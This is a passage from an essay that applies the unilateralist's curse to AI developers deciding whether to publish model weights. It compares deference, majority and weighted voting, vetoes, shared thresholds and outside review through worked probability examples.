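In *Unilateralist*, Baldava describes and simulates one of these experiments. A group wins a prize if it opens the right one of two boxes. It opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private clue and knows how likely it is to be correct. In the simulation, which uses the experiment's data, people insist on box B when their clue is at least about 76% reliable in a group of three, and about 77% in a group of 50. The best threshold is about 75% for the group of three and 97% for the group of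 50.

However, Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this dislike made them more cautious, which reduced the curse. Frontier developers are few and their stakes are high, so the curse may be weaker among them than the formula implies. But the participants in these experiments shared a goal, while each developer profits from its own releases.

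### Sharing evidence, adjusting estimates and deferring in action

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each person in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This can resolve the disagreement, but the members may not know who else could act, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous. For example, scientists who disagree about publishing the genome of a lethal virus can't consult widely without spreading the genome. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence and arguments.

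An agent can instead adjust its own estimate, even if it can't talk to the others. It asks what the project is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an agent proceeds, assuming that the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and that the errors in the estimates have the same spread. With two agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and this threshold rises to 1 with four agents.

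*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* explains the reasoning with yes-or-no judgments, using a result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Your choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, so you should decide as if nobody else will. Suppose there are five agents, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent's impression is right 75% of the time. If the other four would all have gone ahead on a good impression, their inaction means that they all had bad ones. Your own good impression then leaves you with odds of

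> 3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27

or a probability of about 4% that the project is good.

But if everyone reasons like this, everyone holds back, and nobody can infer anything about the others' impressions from their inaction. The stable solution is for each agent with a good impression of the project to go ahead only some of the time. In the post's example of 15 agents who are each right 75% of the time, this is about 15% of the time. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their impression. A majority vote would reduce this to less than 2%, so finding out what the others think works much better than reasoning carefully alone.

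Bostrom and colleagues' third remedy, moral deference, is a form of practical deference, which means letting someone else's judgment settle what you do without having to change your mind. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer might remain convinced that publishing its model's weights would do more good than harm, and still not publish them because the others object.

Many rules would work if everyone followed them. For example, the tallest person able to act could decide for the group, because one person is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. The paper also suggests three rules that are more practical: obeying existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone, holding a majority vote among those able to act, or imagining such a vote and accepting its likely result. American microbiologists temporarily took this kind of approach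 in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The calls for coordinated pacing in 2026 were for a similar agreement among AI companies.

### Five developers of unequal accuracy

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, deferring to the tallest person works as well as deferring to anyone else only because every agent's error comes from the same distribution, which makes them all equally accurate. No agent is superior, so there is no risk of deferring to the wrong one. AI developers do have to work out who their superiors are, and they risk choosing wrongly.

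Suppose publishing the weights has a true value of −1 and the five developers' errors are independent and normally distributed. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for Alder and 1.5 for each of the other four. Alder wrongly favours publication only if its error exceeds 1, which is two of its standard deviations, so this happens 2.3% of the time. For each of the others, an error of 1 is two-thirds of a standard deviation, so each wrongly favours publication 25.2% of the time.

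If each developer acts on its own estimate, the probability that somebody publishes is

> 1 − 0.977 × 0.748⁴ ≈ 0.69

If all five defer to Alder, the figure is 2%. If they all defer to one of the others by mistake, it is 25%. In a majority vote, publication needs at least three votes. Either Alder and at least two of the others favour it, or Alder opposes it and at least three of the others favour it:

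> 0.023 × 0.266 + 0.977 × 0.052 ≈ 0.06

The vote is much safer than letting everyone act and somewhat worse than following Alder. The developers can't be sure that Alder is the best judge, however. If c is the probability that they choose correctly, deferring to their choice is better than voting only if

> 0.023c + 0.252(1 − c) < 0.057

which requires c to be more than about 0.85. Few groups are likely to recognise the best judge that often. Kruger and Dunning's strong students would have managed only about 73% with two tests, and choosing among five companies should be harder. At 73%, deference would let the harmful project go ahead 8% of the time, which is worse than a vote but far better than 69%.

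A weighted vote reduces the harm from favouring the wrong company. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, cite a proof that if judges are independent and each judge's probability p of being right is known, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)). Alder's weight would be 3.8 and each of the others' would be 1.1, so Alder would lose only if all four opposed it. Berend and Sapir call this a balanced expert rule. With Alder as the favoured judge, the harmful project goes ahead 2.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 2.3% from always following Alder. If the developers favour the wrong company, the project goes ahead 15% of the time, compared with 25% if they always follow that company. The rule therefore beats a simple majority if the developers choose the right company at least 71% of the time.

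Berend and Sapir also report simulations that seem to count against majority voting. In groups of five whose members are each right between 50% and 100% of the time, following the best member was the optimal rule in 19.9% of cases, and simple majority in only 2.2%. These figures assume that everyone knows the ranking. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that if nobody knows how accurate the members are, no rule is best for all the accuracies they might have. The group then has to estimate their accuracy from past results, which AI developers mostly lack.

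### Two developers who each think they are the best

Deference also fails if the developers disagree about whom to follow. Suppose Alder and Birch each consider themselves the best judge, while the other three hold back. The project now goes ahead if either of them favours it:

> 1 − 0.977 × 0.748 ≈ 0.27

This is slightly worse than if all five had agreed to follow Birch, who is one of the worse judges. Nobody in this group has abandoned deference on principle, and Alder even has the ranking right. The whole increase from 2% to 27% comes from Birch's mistaken opinion of itself.

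Competition can make such self-regard more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a winner-takes-all race between two developers. It finds that the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason a developer has to launch first if it considers itself safer than its rival. For example, Alder might put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% if it launches a powerful system and 15% if Birch does. If Alder waits, it expects Birch to launch with probability 0.5, so waiting carries a 7.5% risk and launching seems safer. Birch can make the same calculation with the names reversed. If either launch would really carry a 10% risk, their mistaken estimates have led both companies towards a danger they could have avoided by both waiting.

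The paper presents the race as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but it is a different problem. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. In the race, each company thinks that who carries it out matters a great deal. Telling a company that it may be the most optimistic member of the group therefore won't stop it, because it needs evidence that its rival will wait.

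### Correlated errors and other values

The 85% requirement depends on the project and on how correlated the developers' errors are. The table shows how the requirement changes with both. In the last row, every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

| True value of the project | Each acts on its own estimate | All defer to the best | All defer to one of the others | Majority vote | How often the choice must be right to beat a vote |
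|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 87% | 16% | 37% | 20% | 82% |
| −1 | 69% | 2% | 25% | 6% | 85% |
| −2 | 32% | 0.003% | 9% | 0.3% | 97% |
| −1, correlated errors | 53% | 2% | 25% | 15% | 45% |

The case for voting is strongest when the project is very harmful, because three of five developers will hardly ever make such a large mistake independently, while one wrongly chosen leader still might.

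Overlapping errors make the curse milder, because five companies that think alike give the project fewer separate chances to be approved by mistake. They also make voting much less useful, since the companies tend to be wrong together. A group whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 should defer to the member it picks as superior, even if it picks correctly only half the time. Lahno's *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* shows that a majority of equally competent experts can lack authority even when they judge independently, if they all rely on the same evidence. Five companies that read the same public test results fit this description.

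A shared bias does more harm than either. If commercial pressure makes every developer overestimate the project's value by 0.5, a project worth −1 looks to them like one worth −0.5, so the first row applies. Even if they defer to the best judge, the project then goes ahead 16% of the time. A group that suspects such a bias needs the opinion of someone with different interests.

### Warnings and reassurances

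So far a superior's "yes" and "no" have counted equally. If the possible harm is irreversible, a developer should give more weight to a superior's warning than to its reassurance when deciding what to do. It is less clear that the developer should also do this when deciding what to believe.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* includes a simple way to account for one mistake being worse than the other. If wrongly releasing a model would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, a developer should release it only if it is more than 99% confident that the model is safe. Suppose Cedar considers Alder a superior who is right 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or not, and whose evidence is independent of Cedar's. Cedar should then multiply its odds that the model is safe by 9 if Alder thinks it is safe, and divide them by 9 if Alder thinks it is unsafe.

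| Cedar's credence that the model is safe | After Alder says "safe" | After Alder says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8%: hold back | 50%: hold back |
| 95% | 99.4%: release | 68%: hold back |
| 99.5% | 99.9%: release | 95.7%: hold back |

In the bottom row, Alder's warning prevents a release that Cedar would otherwise have made, and in the middle row its reassurance permits one. Alder's warning and its reassurance are equally strong evidence. The harm already makes the standard for release very high, so if Cedar also gives Alder's reassurances less weight because the harm is irreversible, it counts the same reason for caution twice.

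Some superiors' warnings are stronger evidence than their reassurances, because one incident can justify a warning, while a reassurance has to cover every way the model might fail. If Alder warns about 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, its warning multiplies the odds of danger by 14, but its reassurance divides them by only about 3. This difference comes from Alder's record, and it would matter just as much if the harm were easy to undo.

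Irreversibility also gives a developer a reason to wait, even if releasing the model looks worthwhile. Suppose a release is worth 100 if the model is safe and −5,000 if it isn't, and Cedar is 99% confident that it is safe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000, or 49. If three months of testing would settle the question but reduce the value of a safe release to 90, waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 90, or about 89, so Cedar should wait. If Cedar could recall a faulty model and limit the damage to 200, releasing now would have an expected value of 97, and it should release the model.

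A warning that leads to useful tests is worth heeding even if it is probably mistaken. But some tests are inconclusive, and delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, points out that a lone veto is open to the same kind of error as a lone action, so a warning should not automatically stop a project. If any one of the five developers could block publication, a project with a true value of +1 would fail 69% of the time. *Variable Competence and Collective Performance* finds that adding a competent member can always make up for an incompetent one under majority rule, but not always when a decision needs everyone's consent. A worried but careless company could therefore do as much damage with a veto as an optimistic but careless one could by acting alone.

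Requiring everyone's consent can work better than majority rule. *Non-Congruent Views about Signal Precision in Collective Decisions* (2018) models voters who disagree about how accurate their information is but don't realise they disagree. In that model, other voting rules, including unanimity, often outperform a simple majority, partly because people vote against their own information less often than standard models predict. Developers that each overrate their own tests may be in this position. Still, a veto over releases needs some limit, such as expiring after a set period unless the objector produces evidence.

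### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection, which is that history doesn't clearly support their principle, because people whose contemporaries disapproved of them started much of what we now consider progress. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), they find it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

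"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may also have been too deferential, so that the curse helped offset this fault. In that case, the principle of conformity would be more useful today, when scientists win prizes for originality. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. It seems unlikely that so many rash decisions would turn out well by chance, but they may amount to a single large bet on science that happened to succeed.

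Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case. The papers were secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that the papers should stay secret, so an imagined vote among those able to leak them would have gone against leaking. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the information.

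That reply helps Ellsberg, but the result depends heavily on who gets a vote. A vote among the developers able to release a dangerous model leaves out everyone else the model might harm. It also leaves out companies that never built such a model because they thought it too dangerous, which biases the result towards release. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems without resolving them. They also consider whether to exclude a member that intends to ignore the result, since it would influence the others without giving anything up.

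Conformity could also strengthen harmful groups. The 2013 version gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any of them left. Society would be worse off if they all adopted the principle of conformity. Similarly, a habit of deferring to one another could help AI companies avoid disasters, but it could also help them raise prices or hide bad news. An employee who discovers that her company has concealed a danger is in much the same position as Ellsberg. A sensible rule would therefore restrain risky releases but not reports of risks, unless the report itself would be dangerous, as a recipe for a pathogen would be.

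*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects conformity as a general principle. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so giving them another reason to defer would slow progress. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should argue that it would do some specific harm.

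This is a good argument against applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for the release of a dangerous model. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried and then abandoned. Another of the post's heroes, Stanislav Petrov, was a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. He acted alone, but he helped to prevent an irreversible step. Readers of the post raise the same point about technology whose effects nobody can undo, and one suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," a compromise similar to the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues.

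Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often solve the problem without anyone having to be especially wise. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on, even if it might have side effects, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three. By this standard, a developer should worry about the curse less as regulation improves, and more when publishing weights than when releasing a product it can withdraw.

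### Rules that need no agreed ranking

Developers that can't agree on who is superior can still agree on a rule for deciding whether to proceed. The next table shows the results of several such rules for the same five developers, with independent errors. It includes a good project, with a true value of +1, because a useful rule must also allow good projects to go ahead.

| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
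|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its estimate is above 0 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 32% | 97% |
| An outside reviewer must also approve | 11% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 94% |
| Any two objections block the project | 0.5% | 72% |
| Any one objection blocks the project | under 0.01% | 31% |

**A shared threshold** is the easiest rule to adopt, because the companies need not meet, vote or reveal their estimates. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 halves the danger and blocks few good projects. It has much less effect on a developer that makes large errors without knowing it. Alder would wrongly go ahead about once in 30,000 times, but each of the others would still do so 9% of the time. A threshold based on a measurement would be better than one based on a company's own estimate. For example, the developers could agree not to publish the weights of any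 model that helps novices to make a pathogen in a standard test. They would also have to keep the agreement, and several developers have already weakened pledges to pause at danger thresholds.

**A majority vote** does best overall in this table, but it requires the most from competitors. They would have to reveal unreleased products to one another and accept being outvoted, and an agreement that lets rivals delay a product may be illegal. A developer can avoid the legal problem by imagining the vote and holding back, without any agreement, if it thinks most of its rivals oppose publication. It may misjudge their views, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but published safety policies make the guess easier. Limiting the vote to the developers who seem to have the best judgment wouldn't help here. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* recommends averaging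 only the top performers when there are perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from. With five developers, a vote among three would approve the harmful project 7% of the time if Alder were included and 16% of the time if Alder were left out.

**Outside review** doesn't require rivals to trust each other. The figures in the table are based on a reviewer whose errors are independent of the developers' and have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the reviewer a worse judge than Alder but better than the rest. A reviewer as accurate as Alder would reduce the 11% to less than 2% and let 98% of good projects through. But the reviewer must be able to stop a release, and the embedded evaluators that companies have accepted so far mainly inspect and report.

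Developers also must not be able to pick whichever reviewer says yes. If any one of five equally good reviewers can approve the harmful project, it goes ahead 40% of the time instead of 11%, because the most lenient reviewer now decides, just as the most optimistic developer did before.
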